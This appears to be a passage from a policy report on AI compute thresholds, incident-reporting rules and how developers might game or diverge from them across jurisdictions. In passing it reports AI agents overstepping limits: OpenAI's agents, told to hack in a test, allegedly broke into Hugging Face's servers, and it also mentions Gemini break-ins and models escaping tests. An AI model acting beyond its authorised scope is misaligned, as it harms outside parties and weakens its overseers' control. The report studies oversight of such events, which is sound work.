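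The aviation and accounting examples apply less well to incident reports. A runway strip is permanent and a company has months to prepare its annual accounts, but an AI developer may have 72 hours to report an event it doesn't yet understand. Even a complete register of deviations would not have helped OpenAI before it linked the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, because it didn't know it had an incident to report.

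## How reported figures and incident counts are gamed

Some developers will prefer to report a low number, and they can often do so without lying by choosing the most convenient meaning of a term that the rule leaves open. Gaming therefore depends on how clearly officials define their terms as well as on the developer's honesty. A careless developer can also arrive at the same low figure by accident.

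No public record shows a developer understating its compute to escape a legal duty, so any methods for doing so are hypothetical. Some ways of avoiding an incident report resemble events in 2026, but no regulator or court has publicly found that an AI company broke an incident-reporting rule.

### One training run, seven figures

The example run from the European counting rules used 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP, including 2.5 × 10^25 for private synthetic data. The table shows what the developer could report for that run, or for an equally capable rival model, by using one loosely defined term at a time.

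| What the developer does | Term it relies on | Reported figure (10^25 FLOP) | Does the Commission's annex allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts everything the annex includes | | 10.7 | Yes |
| Calls the first 1.5 of pre-training an experiment | "Large pre-training run" | 9.2 | No, if the later run starts from the same parameters |
| Assumes 35% utilisation when its logs show 40% | "Utilisation" | 9.4 | No |
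| Buys the synthetic data from a contractor and omits it | Whose compute counts | 8.2 | No |
| Publishes the synthetic data | "Publicly accessible" | 8.2 | Yes |
| Reports the lowest figure whose margin reaches the true one | "Within 30%" | 8.2 | Not if it knows the true figure |
| Distils an equally capable model from a larger one | "Parent model" | As low as 4.3 | Yes |

Every figure except the full count is below 10^26. Three methods give 8.2 × 10^25, as would an honest count under Erben and colleagues' narrower definition. A regulator who received that number without a breakdown couldn't tell whether it reflected an undercount, a permitted exclusion or a different definition.

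### Where the run begins and ends

Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with "the large pre-training run", which may follow smaller experimental runs. The developer decides which runs were experiments. The guidelines' annex excludes compute that helped the model only through lessons people learned from it. But if a developer continues training the parameters from an "experiment", the annex counts the compute behind them, because the final model inherits those parameters.

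California's wording is less protective. The text of SB 53 in the AGORA archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts compute from the "original training run" and from later changes to "a preceding foundation model". A run that produced only half-trained parameters might fall into neither category. A baseline could avoid the problem by counting every operation that produced parameters the final model kept or started from, whatever the developer called the run.

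Developers could also exploit unclear rules about when training ends. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes a developer whose model is just below a threshold. Training a better model from scratch would cross the threshold, so the developer fine-tunes the old one on general material until the combined compute of the two stages exceeds it. President Biden's order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. The AI Act and the three state laws do count it, which largely closes this gap.

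Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute. They calculate that compute must increase by at least 14.4 percent to reliably improve a model's test results. They add up all rounds of fine-tuning so that a developer can't avoid the limit by splitting a large round into smaller ones. Under this rule, a developer could still train a model with 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP, fine-tune it with another 13 percent, and report 9.2 × 10^25 after using 1.04 × 10^26. Counting all fine-tuning, as the states do, is safer near a threshold.

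### Affiliates and contractors

SB 53 includes a developer's affiliates, meaning companies under common control, when it measures revenue, but its compute clause mentions only changes that "the developer applies". A corporate group could therefore split a training run between two subsidiaries and argue that neither had used enough compute to be a frontier developer. Two unrelated companies could make the same argument. A court might reject it, since the finished model would be over the threshold. The European guidelines are stronger here because they treat work that others do "on behalf of the provider" as part of the model's lifecycle, and they usually treat a consortium's coordinator as the provider.

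Casper and colleagues define a developer as including separate companies in a formal partnership. They acknowledge that companies without a formal agreement could still split a project. A baseline could instead include affiliates, contractors and anyone else who supplies parameters or training data for the project, with or without a contract. It could exempt free resources that the supplier made for general use.

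Suppliers won't always disclose their compute, but a developer can estimate it from the price. Suppose a contractor charges $10 million for synthetic data and rents chips at $2 an hour. A chip rated at 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40 percent utilisation performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so $10 million buys at most about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The true figure is probably lower because the price also covers staff and profit. Casper and colleagues point out that purchases are easy to audit even when the compute behind them is unknown, which is one reason they want a separate cost threshold. Such a threshold would also catch a developer who lowers its compute by paying people to write training data instead of generating it.

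### Distillation and reused models

The Commission's annex excludes the compute that trained a parent model. Pistillo and Villalobos cite experiments in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute. The same saving would reduce the example run to 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The result may not hold for the largest models, and the compute used to generate any private data with the parent would still count. Pistillo and Villalobos also describe model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it, with compute savings of 20 to 76 percent.

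Casper and colleagues point out that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 omitted the compute for another DeepSeek model from which the company had partly distilled V3. The budget was not a legal filing, so this isn't evidence of evasion, but it shows how much a narrow count can leave out.

Adding the parent model's whole compute total to every student would be too crude, because a laboratory that distilled ten small models would count the same training ten times. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest adjusting for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a model reuses an earlier one. A factor that large could bring many modest models under the reporting rules. A better draft would require a separate line that identifies the parent and gives its compute, and would let governments decide whether the parent's duties also apply to the student. New York's original distillation clause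 did something similar.

Stopping developers from publishing synthetic data just to exclude it from their reported compute requires a different remedy. Casper and colleagues suggest an exception for a developer's own recent releases, with a window of about six months. That exception could apply to data as well as models, and it should also cover releases made during the project.

### Utilisation and the error margin

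The European hardware formula depends on average utilisation. Engineers' dashboards often show utilisation as the share of time a chip is busy, which can be close to 100 percent while the chip performs 40 percent of its peak operations, so using the dashboard number would make the compute figure too high. A developer who wants a low figure can instead assume a low utilisation, and lowering it by five percentage points is enough to move the example run below 10^26. A baseline should define utilisation as operations performed divided by the theoretical maximum, and require developers to report it separately with supporting logs.

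The error margin can hide a crossing by itself. The Commission's 30 percent tolerance for a developer's "best judgement" applies to the reported figure:

8.2 × 10^25 × 1.3 = 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP

A reported figure of 8.2 × 10^25, or any figure from about 7.7 × 10^25 up to the threshold, can therefore conceal a true figure above 10^26. A developer who knows the true total is 1.07 × 10^26 can't honestly call 8.2 × 10^25 its best judgement, but a regulator who sees only one number can't tell what the developer knew.

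One solution is to compare the upper end of the range with the threshold. A model reported at 8.2 × 10^25 with a 30 percent margin would then count as over 10^26, unless the developer could show a smaller error. Some models that were actually below the threshold would come under the rules, but their developers could avoid this by measuring more carefully. Under the present rule, a developer near the threshold has no such reason to improve its records.

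### Who checks a compute figure

Governments still rely on developers to report their own compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates several ways to check it:

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing and usage records | Usable now | Miss developers' own data centres and work split among providers |
| Software that recognises AI training from chip and network activity | Usable now with a cooperative cloud provider | 95 percent accurate in tests, but untested against deliberate disguise |
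| Electricity monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | Can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation |
| Meters built into chips | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 more years to spread | No working prototype |

Billing records could confirm how many chips a developer rented and for how long, which would expose a large unreported run. They wouldn't show whether the developer used those chips for an experiment or for the final model. Nvidia's H100 chips already count the operations they perform, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, and someone who controls the chip's software could interfere with them. For now, an auditor would also need the developer's training logs. None of the three state laws requires developers to hand these over.

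### Incidents that need a death or an injury

The state laws require developers to report a theft of model parameters only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a developer whose model is stolen has little reason to find out whether anyone was hurt.

The remedy is to require a report when the event occurs and to record any harm in a separate field. An unauthorised copy of a frontier model's parameters would be reportable at once, even if the harm entry were "no known injury". A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That concern is fair, since a stolen laptop shouldn't require a report. The requirement could cover only theft of a frontier model's parameters and a model's break-ins at other organisations.

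### Dating discovery late

Under California's rule, a company could gain weeks to report an incident by dating its discovery from the end of its internal investigation. The "reasonable belief" test in New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) makes this harder because it depends on the facts the company has, not on when it reaches a conclusion.

A company could still avoid learning the facts, or argue that the engineer who saw an alert wasn't "the developer". A baseline could treat the company as knowing whatever any employee or contractor responsible for monitoring the model knows, and require it to review serious alerts within a fixed time. The incident report should also give the dates of the first alert, the first reasonable suspicion and the formal conclusion, so that a regulator can apply its own starting point for the reporting deadline.

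Those dates matter in the Hugging Face case, where California alleges, so far without proof, that OpenAI missed earlier signs. Mission Local reported that the outside investigators OpenAI gave access to had agreed not to examine whether the company acted properly on what it knew and when, so they could not settle the question.

### Bundling many events into one

An "incident" has no fixed size, so a developer can lower its count by reporting several break-ins as one. It can also split events to stay below a harm threshold. California's definition of catastrophic risk sets a $1 billion threshold for damage from "a single incident". If attackers used the same weakness in a model four times and caused $300 million of damage each time, the attacks would exceed that threshold as one incident but not as four separate ones.

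A baseline needs one rule for deciding whether a report is due and another for counting incidents. The first should add together the harm from events with a shared cause. The second should require the report to give the number of separate events and the dates of the first and last, so that combining events in one report reduces paperwork without lowering the incident count.

Bundling reports can hide a problem even when a regulator permits it, as happened with medical devices. Under an exemption called alternative summary reporting, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let some manufacturers report well-known injuries and malfunctions in periodic summaries that did not appear in its public database. *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices* (Jewett, 2019) reported that in 2016 nearly 10,000 malfunction reports involving surgical staplers went into an internal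 database, while the public one received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, less than 1 percent of the total.

The FDA ended the exemption in 2019 and released the old reports. Its newer scheme still lets manufacturers summarise many malfunctions in one report, but the summaries are public and state how many events they cover. AI regulators could set the same conditions.

### Briefing officials instead of filing a report

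The AI Act requires providers to "report" serious incidents without specifying what makes a communication a report. A company can brief officials by phone and answer their questions without the incident appearing in the statistics. The RubyGems case may be an example, although OpenAI may not have been required to report it.

US cybersecurity disclosures show how the choice of reporting category can distort an incident count. Since December 2023, the SEC has required most listed companies to disclose a cyber incident under one item of Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Companies can disclose other incidents voluntarily under a different item. Some early filers used the mandatory item for incidents they had not found to be material. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who then headed the SEC division that reviews company filings, encouraged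 them to use the voluntary item instead, and many companies did so afterwards. A count of only the mandatory filings would have dropped for a reason unrelated to the number of attacks. The change isn't proof of evasion, because the companies were following official advice, but using the voluntary item also lets a company avoid stating that an incident is material.

Officials could give every company briefing on an AI incident a reference number and record it as a provisional report. The company would then have a fixed period to complete the form or explain in writing why no report was due. Companies that prefer informal talks might then tell officials less, so a provisional report should not count as an admission that the law applied.

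### Blaming a test partner

Developers often pay outside laboratories to test their models. If a model escapes during a test, the developer may blame the laboratory's configuration. The laboratory didn't train the model, so it isn't a frontier developer and has no duty to report. SB 53 covers incidents "pertaining to" a developer's models, which seems broad enough to include outside tests, but the reporting deadline depends on when the developer finds out.

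The deception clause also has an exception for "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A developer could describe almost any internal use as an evaluation. KQED notes that in the Hugging Face case, the models were told to hack but not to break into another company's servers. The exception should therefore end when a model acts outside the test environment or affects anyone who did not agree to take part.

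There is no evidence that Google used an outside laboratory's role to avoid reporting the Gemini break-ins. A baseline could prevent developers from doing this by treating anything the laboratory knows as known to the developer and by requiring test contracts to include a 24-hour notice period.

### Do tighter definitions invite tighter gaming?

The main objection to precise rules is that developers can see exactly how to stay outside them. If regulators count fine-tuning only above 15 percent, for example, some developers will stop at 14 percent. Casper and colleagues quote the economist Jón Danielsson's claim that "any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes."

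In France, firms with 50 or more employees have extra legal duties, such as setting up a works council. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50, probably because of this threshold. A firm that declines to hire a fiftieth worker obeys the law, as does a developer that trains a smaller model to stay below a compute threshold.

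Supporters of precise definitions reply that purpose clauses, audits and penalties can address the cases the definitions miss. A purpose clause might require a developer to disregard any step it took mainly to avoid a threshold. This discourages artificial arrangements, such as dividing a training run between subsidiaries, but it makes the law less predictable, and a company's purpose is difficult to prove.

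A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex shows that loosely worded commitments can be hard to enforce. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that its own safety framework required, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI rejected that reading but called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the model's safety report. The claim remains an allegation. SB 53 bans misleading statements about compliance but excuses those made reasonably and in good faith, and ambiguous wording makes that defence easier.

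Penalties deter gaming only if they are large enough. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a 10^26 FLOP training run costs around $100 million, a hundred times California's maximum penalty per violation. The European maximum of 3 percent of worldwide turnover is a much stronger deterrent for a large company.

Audits probably matter most, and the French case suggests why. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French Companies Under-Report Their Workforce at 49 Employees to Get Around the Law?*, compared firms' own declarations with payroll records and found much less clustering in the payroll data. Many firms had apparently declared fewer workers than they paid. Researchers could see this only because a second record existed. Cloud billing records could serve the same purpose for AI compute, but not for developers that train models in their own data centres.

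## How shared definitions drift apart and are adopted unevenly

Even if two governments adopt the same definition and every developer reports honestly under it, the governments' figures may stop matching after a few years, for three reasons. Developers change how they train models, so an old way of counting compute measures something different. Legislatures amend their copies of a shared text at different times. Regulators and courts come to interpret the same words differently.

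### Developers change how they train models

Each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models used to take roughly 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP in 2025. Instead, it used less than GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier, because OpenAI could gain more from its limited supply of chips by using them for post-training. A government that counted only pre-training compute would have ranked the newer, stronger model lower.

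The shift may partly reverse. Later-stage training is becoming expensive. Josh You, a data analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, told Transformer he doesn't expect a new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. A definition that counts both pre-training and later-stage training would work whether or not the shift reverses.

Erben and colleagues think the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened for other reasons too. Developers generate training data with other models, and they update released models so often that it is hard to say when a modified model has become a new one.

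Better methods also let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold misses some capable models. Epoch AI tested how well benchmark scores predict training compute. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but its training used 7.9 × 10^24, which is under the European threshold. DeepSeek-V2 scored like a model trained with 4.6 times its compute. The predictions are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a single result proves little, but more efficient training would produce gaps like these.

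A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. To stay the same distance below the frontier, its threshold would have had to double four times by August 2026, from 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's threshold. This is only a rough guide, because the largest runs don't grow that steadily, as GPT-5 showed.

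### How many models exceed 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

No public count known as of December 2026 covers the models released that year. The best available figures are a list of models released up to mid-2025 and projections from May 2025:

| Threshold | Models | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 33, and possibly 22 more | Mid-2025 | Epoch AI's list |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2, one of them speculative | Mid-2025 | Epoch AI's list |
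| 10^26 FLOP | About 30 (10 to 80) | Start of 2027 | Projection |
| 10^26 FLOP | 235 (61 to 528) | 2030 | Projection |

The projections come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), and the ranges show its conservative and aggressive scenarios. A steady curve through its two central figures gives 118 models at the end of 2028. That is almost 50% higher than the 81 that *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projected for the same date, although both forecasts show rapid growth.

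The two models on the list above 10^26 are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI estimates Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 but thinks it could have taken as little as 5 × 10^25. Eight of the 33 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure because their developers disclosed too little. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranges from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, which covers almost the whole gap between the European and Californian thresholds.

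The projections also count only new base models. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. If a law treated each version as a separate model and each of 30 base models had four versions, a regulator would have 120 models to track.

The AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the provision. Such a list would let outsiders check whether estimates like Epoch AI's miss any models.

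### Legislatures amend their copies at different times

California, New York and Illinois all use the 10^26 figure from President Biden's revoked order. So did HB 286, a Utah bill that failed in 2026, and so does the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House in July 2026. The number stayed the same each time, but the wording around it did not. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows several differences from California's law:

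| | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Later training that counts | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | "Substantial" modifications |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million in revenue, and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, within 36 months |
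| Theft of parameters, or loss of control | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured | Reportable without injury |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |

A start-up with $60 million in revenue that had spent $2 billion on AI would count as a large developer under the bill but not in California. The Hugging Face attack, which California found to be below its reporting threshold, would probably have been reportable under the bill as a loss of control. According to Capitol Releases, an earlier draft of the bill had a 15-day deadline, and the sponsors reworked the text over seven weeks.

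The three state laws could diverge in the same way, because each state reviews its own law. Suppose California raised its threshold to 10^27 FLOP in 2028 and New York followed a year later. During that year, a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be a frontier model in New York but not in California. California's count of frontier developers would probably fall, even though the companies had not changed.

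### Regulators read the same words differently

Regulators can change who must report without changing the law. The European Commission says on its help site that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in designating it as having systemic risk, and calls its own position on AI agents preliminary. In another set of answers, the AI Office interprets the definition of a general-purpose model and the role of compute thresholds. It compiled the set from questions that companies and others asked at webinars and in consultations, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

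In the United States, each state will interpret the shared wording on its own. Ziosi and colleagues expect California's first decisions, such as which companies its law covers and how officials sort incident reports, to shape its practice for years. If New York's officials took a different view of the same clause, the two statutes would still match word for word, and a register that compared only statutes would show no deviation. To detect this drift, regulators would have to add their guidance and rulings to the register.

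### Who may change a definition

The powers to update a compute threshold differ in speed and in what they cover:

| Jurisdiction | Who can change the threshold | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The Commission, by delegated act | Parliament or the Council can block it |
| California | The Legislature, after a yearly recommendation | The review doesn't cover the incident definition |
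| New York | The legislature | The state's AI office can add reporting requirements by rule, but the threshold is in the statute |
| US federal government, under the FRONTIER Act | A new Under Secretary of Commerce, by rule | Can only raise thresholds |

The European power is the fastest of those now in force, but Article 51(3) of the AI Act sets no timetable or formula for using it. The power does not cover the definition of a serious incident, which only a new law can change. An early version of California's SB 53 gave the Attorney General a similar power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Lawmakers removed it, and the California State Assembly analysis lists the removal among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The law still requires a yearly review, which Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes as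 a response to the risk that a fixed threshold will cover more developers over time.

Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to prepare to replace the measure as well as change the threshold. The Commission could partly do this, because its power also covers the benchmarks and indicators that identify highly capable models. The federal bill would only allow officials to raise the threshold, which would reduce the number of models they have to supervise. If developers learned to build dangerous models with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the Under Secretary couldn't lower the threshold to cover them.

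When a regulator can easily update a definition, the definition stays closer to the technology but can diverge from those in other jurisdictions. If the Commission raised its threshold every year while American legislatures took three years to act, the European and American definitions would repeatedly move apart and then partly converge.

### Adoption in late 2026

The table covers general rules for AI developers. Where a country has none, it shows the nearest duty to report cybersecurity incidents.

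| Jurisdiction | Compute threshold | Incident duty | Deadline | Date of rule or source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10^25 FLOP | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days in the voluntary Code | In force since August 2025 |
| US states | 10^26 in California, New York and Illinois | Critical safety incidents | 15 days in California, 72 hours in the other two | California in force; New York from January 2027; Illinois probably the same |
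| US federal government | None in force | No general duty | None | Order of June 2026 |
| United Kingdom | None | No AI-specific duty | None | April 2026 |
| South Korea | 10^26, with further conditions | Developers must monitor and respond to safety incidents | No fixed deadline for reports | January 2026 |
| Japan | None | No general duty | None | 2025 |
| China | None | Serious cybersecurity incidents | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | November 2025 |
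| India | None | Cybersecurity incidents, including attacks on AI systems | 6 hours | 2022 |
| Australia | None | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | 12 or 72 hours, depending on impact | 2022 |

The governments in the rows from South Korea to Australia may have amended their rules since the dates shown, so anyone using those rows for compliance should check the current official texts. The European wording comes from Article 55, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces. The Commission's new enforcement powers include obtaining access to models, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The United Kingdom relies on its AI Security Institute, which tests models by agreement with their developers.

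South Korea's AI Basic Act uses the same compute threshold as the American states but attaches a different duty to it. Developers who meet the threshold must manage risks and give the government the results, so a shared threshold wouldn't produce matching incident reports.

The shortest deadlines are in countries without an AI-specific reporting rule, and they mostly apply to the victim of an attack. If OpenAI's agents had broken into an Indian company's servers, the company would have had to report the break-in within six hours of noticing it. OpenAI would have known more about the cause but probably would have had no duty to report to India. A baseline that covered only developers would therefore miss many of the reports that governments already receive.

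### Investment and different fears

Governments compete for AI companies and worry that strict rules will drive them away. President Trump postponed signing an executive order on advanced AI in May 2026 because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, according to Newsday (2026). On 2 June he signed an order that makes participation voluntary. It asks developers for up to a month of early access to their models, down from 90 days in a draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

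California lawmakers made similar concessions to opponents of SB 53, dropping mandatory audits and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

Estimates of what such rules cost are weak. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the group assumes would follow, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The figure is little help in estimating the cost of reporting rules because it covers all kinds of state AI laws.

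Governments also focus on different harms. The European Union includes breaches of fundamental rights among its incidents, while California concentrates on catastrophes. India requires reports of attacks on AI systems because its rule protects computer networks. Utah's failed bill combined a 10^26 threshold with child protection plans for popular chatbots. CSIS warns that disagreements over definitions and scope may look small but have often blocked legislation. Some of these differences are deliberate, and a common baseline should record them rather than try to remove them.

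### Federal policy in the United States

For more than a year, the main dispute over federal AI law has been whether it should pre-empt, or override, state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a 10-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

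In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, replied that the agency has no power to pre-empt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The group's case seems strong on the executive order, because an order to federal officials can't repeal a state statute.

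Pressure can stop or weaken state legislation without a court ruling. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that HB 286 was "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate after passing a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the bill, plans to reintroduce it. In May Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original.

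As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would pre-empt state law by statute, barring states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas, including incident reporting. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office said the aim was to replace a patchwork of state rules with a uniform national standard. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised summary that makes the federal rules a minimum, so more protective state laws would survive. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which improves her chances in the House, though a president who opposes strict rules could still veto the bill.

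A floor would require someone to decide which state laws are "more protective". New York's 72-hour deadline matches the bill's, but its rule on loss of control is weaker because a developer must report only if there is an injury. California's law is weaker on both points. Officials who compared whole laws could decide either way on New York, while comparing them clause by clause would mean writing most of a register of deviations.

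The administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and none of those commitments would give governments comparable compute figures or incident reports.

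### Secrecy

The June order also shows how secrecy can keep countries' definitions from matching. It directs federal agencies to design a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A law firm's summary described that level as an amount of compute, but the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* ties it to cyber capability. Because the threshold is secret, other countries can't copy it and outsiders can't check which models exceed it.

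In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published a letter asking Trump to release the framework behind the order. The signatories objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems. Officials have a reasonable case for hiding the test questions, since a developer could train a model to fail them, but that doesn't justify hiding the whole framework. A register could at least record that the United States uses a capability test with a classified threshold.

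State laws have secrecy rules too. California's Office of Emergency Services must leave out of its annual incident summary anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the text at Counsel Stack. These omissions would make it even harder to spot an incident that several states had each counted.

### How the Basel Committee grades deviations

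The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, sets minimum rules on the capital that banks must hold to absorb losses. These rules have no legal force until members write them into their own law. Since 2012, the Committee has used its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme to measure how far members' rules depart from the shared text.

A team of experts, mostly from other members, compares the local rules with the Basel text and lists the deviations. It then estimates how much each one changes the capital ratios of the country's large international banks. A deviation that affects a tenth of a percentage point of one bank's ratio matters less than one that affects every bank. The review gives each part of the rules, and the whole, one of four grades:

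| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Compliant | No material differences |
| Largely compliant | Differences have a limited effect |
| Materially non-compliant | Differences could materially affect financial stability or fair competition |
| Non-compliant | Rules missing, or differences could have severe effects |

In December 2014 the Committee graded the European Union materially non-compliant overall and the United States largely compliant. One of the European Union's deviations exempted banks from a capital charge on derivatives contracts with many companies, pension funds and governments. The charge covers the risk that the other party's credit will worsen.

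The method improves on ICAO's audit score, in which every question counts equally. It also encourages members to correct their rules before publication, because reviewers can take into account changes made during the review. But a poor grade carries no penalty, and the European Union kept its exemption.

AI regulators could grade deviations from a base definition by how many models or incidents they affect. If the base definition used the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a jurisdiction that chose 10^26 would leave out 23 of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list that have compute estimates, which is clearly material. Reviewers couldn't yet grade a deviation that excluded synthetic data, because developers don't publish how much compute they use for it.

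## A worked draft of a baseline with listed deviations

This illustrative baseline consists of a compute sheet, an incident form, and rules for the register in which governments list their deviations. No government or standards body has proposed it, and lawyers would have to tighten the wording before anyone could enforce it.

### The compute sheet

A developer fills in one sheet for each model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold. California, New York and Illinois would list their 10^26 FLOP threshold as a deviation and ignore the sheets for models below it.

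| Line | What the developer counts | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Pre-training by or for the developer, including earlier runs whose parameters the model kept | A developer can call the start of a run an "experiment" |
| C2 | Fine-tuning and other later training, except reinforcement learning | President Biden's order didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted |
| C3 | Reinforcement learning, including the model's attempts as well as the updates | For AlphaGo Zero, the updates took less than 1 percent of the compute |
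| C4 | Generating synthetic data that wasn't public when the project began, including discarded data | A developer could publish its data to lower its figure |
| C5 | Training of another developer's model that this one started from or merged in | The Commission counts this compute, but Casper and colleagues would leave out open models |
| C6 | Training of a parent model used for distillation | New York lost its distillation clause when it copied California's text |

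The base figure is the sum of C1 to C5. The developer records C6 separately so that a government that wants to count parent models has the number.

Developers often release several versions of a model that differ only by a little fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers may want to regulate the whole family in such cases. The draft therefore uses one sheet per base model, with a short addition for each later version.

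A government may add or remove only compute that has its own line on the sheet, so one that wants to exempt safety training must first ask for a safety line in the next version. The developer must also enter each operation on only one line. If a developer spent 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP generating synthetic data for safety training and entered it on both a safety line and line C4, a country that excluded both lines would subtract the same compute twice.

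### Reconciling the example run

The formula for any jurisdiction is:

*F = B + d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ*

*F* is the local figure, *B* is the base figure, and each *d* is the effect of one listed deviation, positive if the deviation adds compute and negative if it removes some.

Suppose that Country A excludes synthetic data and lists this as deviation A-1. The example run from the European counting rules then reconciles like this:

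| Line | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| C1: pre-training | 6.2 |
| C3: reinforcement learning | 2.0 |
| C4: private synthetic data | 2.5 |
| **Base figure** | **10.7** |
| A-1: leave out C4 | −2.5 |
| **Figure for Country A** | **8.2** |

The base figure is 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP and Country A's is 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If Country A's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the model falls below it, and readers can see that deviation A-1 is the only reason.

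The register entry for A-1 might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Changes | Line C4 |
| Local rule | Leaves out compute used to generate synthetic data |
| Reason | Developers rarely train on everything they generate |
| In force | 1 January 2028 |
| Expires | 31 December 2030 |
| Effect on the example run | −2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

In *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, lobbyists used this argument to ask the European Commission to stop requiring developers to track this compute. They said an entire synthetic dataset is unlikely to end up in the final training material. The Commission counts discarded data anyway. Country A can list its deviation without winning that argument, but it must publish its reason.

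The last item in the entry uses the same example run for every deviation, so readers can compare the deviations' effects. A-1 removes almost a quarter of the total, whereas another country's deviation might remove 1 percent.

Rounding can create a false gap. Subtracting 2.5 × 10^25 from the rounded 1.1 × 10^26 that the Commission would receive gives 8.5 × 10^25 instead of 8.2 × 10^25. Developers should therefore keep three significant figures on every line and round only the result.

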